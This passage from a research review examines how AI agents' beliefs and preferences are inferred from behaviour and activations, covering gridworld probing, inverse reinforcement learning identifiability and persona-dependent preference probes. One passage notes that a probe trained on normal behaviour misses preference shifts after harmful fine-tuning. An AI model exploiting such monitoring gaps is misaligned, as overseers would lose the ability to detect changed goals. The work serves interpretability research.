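The other columns are less favourable to this explanation. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the decoded map accurately captured the agent's beliefs, and the agent acted on them, more of its moves should have been optimal on the decoded map than on the true grid. Out of every 1,000 moves on the smallest grids, the decoded map accounts for about 13 of 27 mistakes but makes about 86 correct moves look wrong. On the largest grids, it accounts for about 128 of 213 mistakes and makes about 131 correct moves look wrong.

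Arghal and colleagues attribute the poorer fit to choosing a single square from a blurred map. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps matched more moves than the true grid did. But some improvement was inevitable, because each extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as optimal. A better comparison would use the true grid with the agent and the goal displaced at random by a similar distance. This comparison would also help to interpret the 57.9%, because two of the four moves are often optimal on a sparse grid, so some mistakes would count as optimal even on an arbitrary map.

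The activations also contained some information about later moves. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to read the next ten moves at once, so that it could not work out later moves from its earlier answers. Its accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% before the model reasoned to 66.5% afterwards. From the activations before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave better results than those from after it. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%, so the model may replace broad information about the grid with information about its next move.

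The researchers had less success when they tried to change the agent's moves by copying in activations from a version of the grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once did change it, when the edit covered the part of the prompt containing the grid or the token (a word or part of one) just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid, so the result doesn't establish that the agent uses the particular map the probe decoded.

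### Splitting regret in two

Okcu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the earlier study, combined decoded beliefs with inferred values to separate the penalty for acting inconsistently with a belief from the penalty for being uncertain.

Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the probes assign to state $s$, and let $V(s,a)$ be the inferred value of the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$. The researchers inferred these values from the agent's choices, using the exponential rule. If the agent takes action $a$, its expected regret is

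$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_{a'} V(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[V(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over states weighted by $q$. This is how much worse the agent expects to do than if it could learn the state before choosing. It has two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q\big[V(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[V(s,a)\big],$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_{a'} V(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q\big[V(s,a')\big].$$

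$R$ is the belief-action gap, the amount the agent loses by not taking the best single action given its belief. $I$ is the value of information, the amount it would gain by learning the true state before taking the best action.

Consider an invented agent that believes it is in state A with probability 0.6 and in state B with probability 0.4:

| Action | Value in A | Value in B | Expected value |
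|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The agent goes left, but going right has a higher expected value given its belief, so $R = 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. If it could learn the state first, it would go left in A and right in B, with an expected value of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$. So $I = 1.4 - 0.8 = 0.6$, and the total regret is 0.8. Going right would have reduced $R$ to zero, but the agent would still have had a regret of 0.6 because it didn't know which state it was in.

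This split suggests whether an agent needs better information (large $I$) or needs to make better use of the information it has (large $R$). But the diagnosis depends on the table's values being right for the agent. If going left in A were really worth 2 to this agent, left would have an expected value of 1.2 and $R$ would be zero. An observer who used the table would then wrongly conclude that the agent had failed to act on its belief.

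### Before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues applied these formulas to 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, from 200 runs on a single 9 by 9 grid with a key and a door. A state consisted of the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open, which gave 142 possible states. To take measurements before the model reasoned, they made it choose a move straight from the prompt. They trained the probes on 80% of the states and held out the rest.

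| Average | All decisions: before | All decisions: after | Held-out states: before | Held-out states: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Entropy measures how widely the decoded belief is spread over possible states. The belief-action gap fell by over 40% across all decisions, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about its surroundings more precise.

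### Weaknesses in the estimates

The inferred values are a weak basis for measuring the gap before reasoning. In states held out from fitting, the value model predicted only 29.2% of the moves the agent made without reasoning, and random guessing among the four options would get 25%. The agent also made some moves more often than others, so always guessing the most common one would beat 25% and might beat the model. The high $R$ before reasoning could therefore mean that the researchers inferred the wrong preferences, rather than that the agent failed to act on the right ones.

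A separately fitted value model predicted 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning. A model that predicts choices better tends to rate the chosen moves more highly, which reduces $R$, so some of the fall in $R$ may come from the better fit. Okcu and colleagues found that $R$ changed in the same direction for several values of $\beta$, but changing $\beta$ would not correct a poor set of preferences.

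The probes were also less accurate after reasoning. In held-out states, they identified 34.8% of positions exactly before reasoning and 13.1% after it, and placed 95.5% within one square before and 60.8% after. Blurring a decoded belief can lower the measured $R$ and raise the measured $I$ even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the invented agent knows that it is in state B and goes left anyway. Its true $R$ is 2 and its true $I$ is zero. If a blurred probe assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, the formulas give an $R$ of 0.2 and an $I$ of 0.6.

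The results show signs of this effect. Before reasoning, $R$ was 0.514 and the decoded beliefs had an entropy of 1.106 in the decisions for which all the probes were correct both before and after reasoning. In the held-out states, $R$ was lower, at 0.316, and entropy was higher, at 2.788, although the value model was the same.

Blur in the decoded beliefs probably doesn't explain the whole fall in $R$. The decoded beliefs for held-out states before reasoning were more blurred than those for all decisions after reasoning, yet $R$ was higher (0.316 against 0.268). The two results come from different states and different value models, so comparing them can't show how much of the fall came from better use of beliefs. A test could use one value model throughout and replace the decoded belief with the true state, which the agent could see. Any remaining change in $R$ would come from the agent's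 moves.

Okcu and colleagues also fitted the value model to the moves of a planning program that always takes a shortest path. In a separate test with a four-room grid, this raised the model's accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%, using the same activations. They infer that the activations contain a clearer ranking of good moves than the agent's behaviour shows. But a fitted model may extract a ranking that the agent never uses.

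A model that assumes the agent prefers shortest paths might also describe its decisions better than the fitted values do. When the researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points, the move it currently preferred was on a shortest path 76.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for the fitted values, because they come from different samples and more than one move can be on a shortest path. Still, on the joint view, researchers should try this simpler model before they interpret a large $R$ as a failure to act on beliefs.

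### When the agent settles on a move

To track how a choice formed, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at up to 80 points in its reasoning and made it answer. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which its preferred move never changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same at points before the model had mentioned any candidate move, so the model wasn't just repeating an answer it had already written.

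It is only possible to tell in hindsight when the model committed to a move. It changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, and even when it gave a move a probability above 0.9, it had an 8.9% chance of switching later. In 753 decisions, the written reasoning clearly stated the final move, but the model's preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

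If the model changed its preferred move because it had corrected a false belief, its answers to questions about the grid should have changed at the same time. The questions covered whether each of the four neighbouring squares was a wall, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions examined, but any of these answers became correct or incorrect in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

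These questions cover only the agent's immediate situation. When the whole grid is visible, much of the task is working out which route is shorter, and the model's estimate of this could change without changing its answers about nearby walls. The results therefore count against corrections to beliefs about the current state, but not to beliefs about routes. A revised decision model could include the estimated distance to the goal through each neighbouring square. Arghal and colleagues decoded the overall distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps, so a probe for these separate distances seems worth trying. If the revised model is right, the ranking of these distances should change when the preferred move changes.

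The model's answers were still somewhat useful for predicting when an optimal preference would turn into a worse one within the next three sentences. Adding them to a forecast based on the model's current preferences raised the score for detecting these rare events from 0.273 to 0.334, where random ranking would score 0.066. Okcu and colleagues also found activation patterns that were more common when the preferred move changed, but the same patterns appeared whether the new move was better or worse. They seem to accompany changes of mind in general, so researchers could not use them alone to detect that the agent had noticed a mistake.

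### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues next tested what would change the model's choice by taking the prompt from one decision and adding part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. In 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that the added reasoning had led to, depending on how much of the reasoning they included. It gave 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made for that prompt. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its answer in only 5.8% of cases.

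Adding a single sentence could also change the model's preferred move. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added a claim that its second choice was the correct move. The model always switched to that move when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

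Okcu and colleagues' activation edits redirected the choice far less often than the text edits did, in at most 20.8% of cases. Text affects the model only through its activations, so this comparison doesn't show that the text drives the decision more than the activations do. Transplanting reasoning also replaced everything the model had written so far, while the activation edits covered at most 12 tokens in a single layer, so the model could still recover its original choice from the earlier text. The added sentence supplied a new argument, so its effect shows that the model is easy to persuade, but it doesn't show that the model normally decides by reading such sentences.

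A fairer comparison would transplant the activations for the whole stretch of reasoning, in every layer, and then reduce the number of tokens and layers until the effect disappeared. The smallest edit that still worked may be changing the belief or preference behind the choice. Researchers could test which of the two it changes by applying the same edit in a grid where the goal is somewhere else. If the edit changes where the agent believes it is, the agent should make a different move, the one that leads from that position to the new goal, whereas an edit that only favours going left should still send it left.

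## Whether more behavioural testing can settle what an agent wants

A few well-chosen behavioural tests can resolve some ambiguities about what an agent wants. Moving the parcel and the red door together, for example, was enough to distinguish between three descriptions of the delivery robot. But other ambiguities remain after every possible behavioural test. Whether tests can resolve an ambiguity depends largely on what the observer may assume about how the agent turns its preferences into actions.

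### One policy, several rewards

Suppose the robot can enter either of two rooms, and always enters the one with a parcel in it, wherever testers put the parcel. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split such an agent into a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Several pairs fit the robot:

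| Reward for the parcel room | Reward for the empty room | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Goes to parcels whatever the rewards are |

Write $p(R)$ for the policy that planner $p$ produces from reward $R$. Every planner has an opposite, $-p$, which treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative. So

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

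This holds in every environment, so no behavioural test can separate the first two rows. Behavioural tests cannot rule out the third row either, because its planner already contains the whole policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't identify what an agent wants. Negating both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the description, and a planner that ignores the reward takes little more to describe than the policy itself. They conclude that the observer has to add an assumption about the agent's rationality or preferences that observation cannot supply.

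All three rows predict the same actions, so a behaviourist can accept the proof and deny that it matters. MacDermott and colleagues' measure likewise gave the same score to a mouse that sought cheese and one that avoided it. But the choice between rows matters to someone who wants to use the reward for another purpose. If developers copied the robot's reward into a standard training program, the first row would produce a robot that fetches parcels, the second a robot that avoids them, and the third a robot with no preference.

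### Rewards that cancel out

Most methods rule out the second and third rows by assuming that the agent maximises its reward, perhaps with some noise. That still leaves many possible rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this problem in machine learning and in economics, where researchers infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. A central result concerns the transformation

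$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later, and $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. Over $T$ steps, the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

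because each state's $\Phi$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\Phi$ is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

Suppose the robot's dock has two doors. The east door leads to a room with a parcel, and the west door leads to an empty room. In either room the robot can only search, which ends the run and gives a reward of 1 in the east room and 0 in the west. With $\gamma = 0.5$, going east is worth 0.5 at the dock and going west is worth 0. If $\Phi$ is 4 for the west room and 0 everywhere else, going west gives an immediate reward of 2, but searching the west room then gives a reward of $-4$, which is worth $-2$ at the dock. Going west is still worth 0, so the robot goes east under both rewards.

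The two rewards can predict different behaviour if a builder changes the west door so that it leads outside and ends the run. Under the original reward, the robot still goes east. Under the new one, if the 2 is a reward for the action of going west, the robot goes west because it can collect the 2 without incurring the penalty of 4. Rawat and Rust warn that rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour once actions have different consequences. If the 2 is instead a reward for arriving in the west room, the robot can't collect it through the changed door, and both rewards predict that it goes east.

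The grid that Okcu and colleagues used has 142 states and four moves. A policy on it has $142 \times 3 = 426$ free probabilities, since the four in each state must sum to one, but a reward for every state and move has 568 numbers. The policy therefore leaves 142 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each value of $\Phi$. Economists often remove this freedom by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for quitting. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit every observed choice and still fail in new conditions. In an extreme case, one can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. Under the exponential rule with $\beta = 1$, an agent with that reward would behave exactly as observed, but the reward only restates its behaviour.

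### Choosing the environments

The west door example suggests changing the building and watching the agent again. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much this can reveal when the reward depends only on the state. They call an ambiguity representational if it remains in every environment. For example, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the agent's choices, so no test can detect either change. A reward that is the same in every state also can't be ruled out by any test, because it makes any behaviour optimal.

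An ambiguity is experimental if two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments tested so far. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and some of those paths pass through square y. The agent might value only x, or it might also value y a little. Its behaviour in a second maze shows that it does value y. In a third, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which limits how much more it can value x than y.

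If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a short series of tests removes all the experimental ambiguity. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one forever or move to the other. Each test eliminates half the remaining states until only the best is left, and a similar series finds the worst. In the remaining tests, the agent chooses between staying in a given state and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the best. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent, which fixes that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can do this for all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error of $\epsilon$. For 16 states and an error of 0.01, about 15 environments are enough.

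Real experimenters have less control, and Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only add walls to a 10 by 10 grid. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1, and the rest have none. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. Amin and Singh propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

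An agent's preferences can be easier to infer if it makes mistakes. A perfect agent's choice shows only which option is better, while the choices of an agent that follows the exponential rule also show how much better, because it picks the better option more often when the gap is larger (88% of the time rather than 73%, for example). Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing such an agent in two environments can determine its reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two.

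These results hold only for an agent that understands each new environment and chooses well in it. The maze-solving mouse and the CoinRun agent may not qualify, because researchers test them in layouts unlike those they trained in. If the delivery robot just repeats a route, testing it in enough new buildings will rule out every reward except a constant one. The observer would then correctly conclude that no goal explains the robot's behaviour, but an agent with a goal and poor navigation could produce the same result.

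### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far an agent can depart from the assumed choice rule before the observer infers a reward that ranks policies wrongly. Assuming the wrong $\beta$ in the exponential rule is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, but assuming the wrong discount factor is more serious.

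Suppose the robot leaves a parcel it could take at once and goes to a crate two moves further away. If its discount factor is 0.9 per move, the crate must be worth at least $1/0.9^2 \approx 1.23$ parcels to it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 would conclude that the crate is worth at least 4 parcels. That observer would expect the robot to choose one crate over three parcels at the same distance, and could easily be wrong.

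Skalse and Abate later concluded, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that very mild errors in the choice rule can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. More testing can correct some errors in the choice rule. Offering the crate and the parcels at the same distance would expose the mistake above, and varying the distance would help measure the discount. But the observer must first suspect that the assumed discount is wrong. An observer who treats it as known can collect thousands of choices at one distance and become increasingly certain of the wrong reward.

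### Known goals, unknown beliefs

Knowing an agent's goal would not be enough to predict its behaviour either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make three generous assumptions: the observer can measure what the agent is maximising, the agent always picks the option it believes is best, and it has correct beliefs about what its decisions do in the training environment. They then ask what the agent will do when something changes.

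In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a certain level. In training, 40% of patients had that level naturally. The AI knows how the treatments work for those patients, but nothing in training shows what would happen to the other 60% if a drug gave them the same level. Two sets of beliefs fit the record equally well:

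| Patients, all at the new blood pressure | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% who have it naturally | half | all |
| The other 60%, first set of beliefs | none | two thirds |
| The other 60%, second set of beliefs | all | none |
| Everyone, first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone, second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

With the first set of beliefs the AI picks B, and with the second it picks A. The 40% of patients who had the level naturally contribute 0.2 to B's advantage, and the other 60% could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the advantage the AI believes B has could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If 90% of patients had the level naturally and the treatments worked for them in the same proportions, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and an observer could rule out the AI picking A.

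Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are the best obtainable from behaviour under these assumptions. Watching the AI in more environments narrows them. The record rules out nothing if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, or if it is maximising some unknown stand-in for health. But if the stand-in also indicates health at least 90% of the time when the measured marker does, the range of B's possible advantage widens only slightly, to between −0.64 and 0.82.

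More behavioural testing would work here if someone could run it safely, for instance by giving the AI simulated patients who take the drug. The limit of such testing is a serious problem in situations that nobody can stage in advance.

### What a capable agent gives away

Another result is more encouraging for behavioural testing. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an agent can achieve many different goals on request, an observer can recover how the environment works from the agent's choices alone.

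The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a robot has to cross a slippery ramp 100 times. At the start it must commit to one of two outcomes, slipping at most $k$ times or slipping more than $k$ times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. A competent robot commits to whichever is more likely. If it switches from "more" to "at most" when $k$ reaches about 30, the observer can infer, without seeing it slip, that its policy reflects a slipping probability of about 0.3.

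For an agent that can handle goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence, and whose chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error. This error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

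The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the environment from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect. The theorem also covers only agents that see their whole environment. It shows that the policy contains information about the environment, but it doesn't show that the agent plans with that information. Nor does the theorem apply to an agent trained for one task, yet in the Sokoban studies researchers found part of a model of box movements in such an agent's kernels, and evidence that the agent uses it.

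Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three related problems. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and an environment, and their method derives the environment from a policy and a goal. Each needs two known inputs, but someone observing a reward-trained agent in an unfamiliar setting may have only the policy.

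### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to infer an agent's preferences and planning errors at the same time. They had three open-weight language models play games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. In each round a model chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund.

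The preferences are weights on the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and an environmental outcome. The probability of each action is

$$P(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a \mid s) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a \mid s)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ comes from planning to the end of the game, $p_{\text{one}}$ from looking one round ahead, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. So $\omega$ measures short-sightedness and $\epsilon$ measures how often the model picks at random. Further parameters cover discounting, consistency, and a habit of repeating the last action.

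Abels and colleagues gave the models instructions describing 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Fitting preferences and errors together predicted choices in withheld scenarios better than assuming the instructed preferences and fitting only errors. It also generally did better than fitting preferences and assuming near-perfect planning. Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences did. This transfer suggests that the fitted preferences captured more than the quirks of one game.

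When the models had no instructed priorities, standard questionnaires from behavioural economics suggested that they valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own, but their choices in the games suggested that they gave it almost no weight. The models earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted even in the final round, where short-sightedness cannot explain the difference because there is no future to plan for.

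Other results remain ambiguous. For models told to care only about the environment, the fitted environmental weight averaged 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another where players drew on a shared resource. The models may have cared less about the environment in the second game, or misjudged, in a way the error terms do not capture, how their choices would affect the resource. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. They also build in the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must add. Their $\beta$ cannot be negative, which excludes an agent that minimises its reward, and their starting probabilities favour agents that plan well.

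### Whether internal access escapes the problem

Looking inside the agent may not remove this ambiguity, because explanations of a network's internals have an identifiability problem too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tried the two common strategies. One finds a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interprets it. The other starts with an algorithm and searches for activations that implement it. With the first strategy, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms passed the standard editing tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations.

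Networks can compute the same function in different ways. For example, a network might compute "exactly one of two inputs is true" as "at least one is true, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A single unit is also ambiguous. If its activation is high when at least one input is true, a researcher could equally well treat low activation as the meaningful value and label the unit "neither is true".

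The same freedom means that the sign of a reward can't be read directly from the network. A number that falls as the robot nears a parcel could be a cost that the robot minimises or the negative of a value that it maximises, and nothing in the activations labels it as either. Richens and colleagues raise related doubts about probes, since supervised training can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the probe. They also think that trying to prove an agent has a world model by editing its representations risks circularity, because the test relies on the agent responding sensibly to the edit, which already presupposes such a model.

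The result from Méloux and colleagues is weaker than it may look because their functions have so few possible inputs that many explanations can fit all of them. A larger task would offer more chances to rule out wrong explanations. Researchers also don't need a unique circuit to answer a coarser question. In Sokoban, the 2024 probes and the later path channels located the plan differently, but both implied that the agent stores its future moves, which was enough to provide evidence against the idea that it acts on rules of thumb.

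Access to an agent's internals replaces some assumptions with others, but it can still reduce the uncertainty about what the agent wants. If two agents make the same choices in every test anyone can run but compute them differently, researchers can use activations to tell them apart. In the medical example, researchers could predict the AI's choice without a trial if they had a trustworthy reading of what it believes about the other 60% of patients. To trust that reading, they need to assume that the same activations mean the same thing after the shift, and that the edits used to validate it did not push the network into states it never normally enters. To forecast from behaviour instead, they need to assume that the choice rule and the preferences stay the same, and to know what the agent believes about the new situation.

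Experiments on agents whose goals are already known would show which assumptions hold up better. Researchers could build pairs of agents that make the same choices in a large set of ordinary tests, but for different reasons. One might value crates highly and discount future rewards steeply, while the other values crates less and discounts little. One team would design further behavioural tests, a second would study the networks, and both would predict the agents' choices in layouts neither team had seen. If the behavioural team caught up as it ran more tests, the ambiguity would have come only from a shortage of tests. If its predictions stopped improving and remained worse than the other team's, the networks would contain information that those tests could not supply. Neither team could tell whether an agent maximises a reward or minimises its negative, but this would not affect their predictions.

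## Whether preference and value representations in language models drive choices

Anyone who infers an agent's preferences from representations in its network has to show that those representations influence its choices. A language model can represent an outcome as good without choosing anything because of it. For example, when a model summarises a restaurant review, it probably represents whether the reviewer liked the meal, even though it isn't choosing a meal itself.

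### From decoding to causal use

Researchers can fit a utility to each task from a model's pairwise choices between tasks. The weakest evidence that the model computes something like these utilities when it chooses is that a probe can predict them from its activations. This might only show that the model represents what each task is about. For example, if the model usually avoids harmful requests, a probe that detects harmful requests will predict its utilities fairly well.

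To test for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to check that it isn't flexible enough to fit anything. They can also train it on a separate text encoder's representation of the tasks to see how much the wording alone predicts. A probe that beats both controls may still depend on peculiarities of the sampled tasks, so researchers should also test whether it predicts choices on new topics and under new instructions.

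A representation of preference or value can predict a model's new choices without causing them. A car's speedometer predicts how far the car will go in the next minute, but moving the needle by hand won't change the car's speed. The strongest evidence that a representation drives choices is that editing it changes them, while random edits of the same size do not. This comparison is necessary because random edits also often changed the agent's choices in Sokoban.

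Editing a direction can change a model's choices even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. To test whether it does, researchers have to remove the direction and see whether the choices change.

### A reading that follows the persona

The most thorough attempt to meet these standards comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They assembled 6,000 tasks, ranging from maths problems to harmful requests, and had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which task in a pair to carry out. After fitting a utility to each task from these choices, they trained a linear probe to predict it,

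$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the model's activations at the end of a prompt containing that one task. They call $w$ the preference vector.

On tasks held out from training, the predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 with a whole topic held out at a time. Probes trained on a text encoder did worse, especially on held-out topics.

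Wording could still explain part of this, so the researchers also kept the tasks fixed and changed how much the model should like them. They put a ten-sentence biography in the prompt for the model to play and rewrote one sentence. In one case, the character either loved talks on AI or was bored by them, so both versions mentioned the subject. The task that matched the rewritten sentence ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen, which could not have happened if the probe's output depended only on the task.

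Larger changes of character gave less clear results. Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist they called "evil", and fitted separate utilities for each. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. But when a probe trained only on the assistant was applied to activations recorded under the evil persona, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, so it wasn't just predicting the assistant's preferences. In all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

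This shows that the personas share some of the representation, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. In the 30 pairings that left out the assistant, the probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, and at 0.43 with those of the persona making the choices. A transferred probe therefore still mostly predicts the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

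When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, instead of just prompting it, the assistant's probe barely transferred, with a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, since a probe for an ordinary Llama model transferred weakly to a version trained to give harmful advice. Still, someone who monitors a model with a probe trained on its normal behaviour could miss the most important changes in its preferences.

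The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, where a prompt to lie compulsively reverses the difference. Because this test involves no choice between tasks, the vector may represent something broader than how much the model favours a task, such as whether a piece of text is right or acceptable for the character the model is playing.

### Steering and removal

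Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector affects choices by adding it to Gemma's activations for the words of one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The edits were at most 6% of the typical size of the activations. Over that range, the probability that Gemma chose the first task went from about 1% to about 99%, while edits along a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the range after seeing some of the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

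Steering also worked under all six persona prompts, and the average probability went from about 5% to 95%. It could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, so the vector doesn't simply strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues do not rule out that steering makes one task more salient, which could change the choice without changing how good the task seems.

They also have tentative evidence about where the choice forms. Steering the activations on the words of the tasks worked best in layers 17 to 26. In a separate experiment, they replaced the activations at the end of a prompt with those from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. Replacing them in every layer reversed the choice 57% of the time. Replacing them in a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, but in layers 28 to 34 it reversed more than half of the choices. This fits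 a process in which Gemma evaluates the tasks as it reads them, then stores a choice that later layers use.

But Gemma's choices don't seem to depend on the vector. When the researchers removed that direction from the activations, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same. The model may spread the same information over many directions, or one direction may be too small a part of the activations for its removal to matter. When they removed a random direction instead, only 75% to 96% of the choices stayed the same. Removing one direction can evidently disturb the network much more than removing another, so a random direction is a weaker control than it seems.

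The vector predicted utilities slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering with it changed the probability of choosing a task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much larger edits didn't help. The test used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each word through only some of its components, which Gilg and colleagues suggest could weaken an edit to a single layer. So Qwen may use a preference representation that this method can't control, or the probe may have found a by-product that doesn't drive choices.

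For Gemma, the results refine the behavioural utility model. They support the idea that a graded evaluation of the options can influence the choice. They also show that the model needs to account for the active persona, because utilities fitted to the assistant poorly predict what the same network will choose in another role. The Qwen results are much more limited and show only that the fitted utilities have an internal correlate.

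### Expecting success

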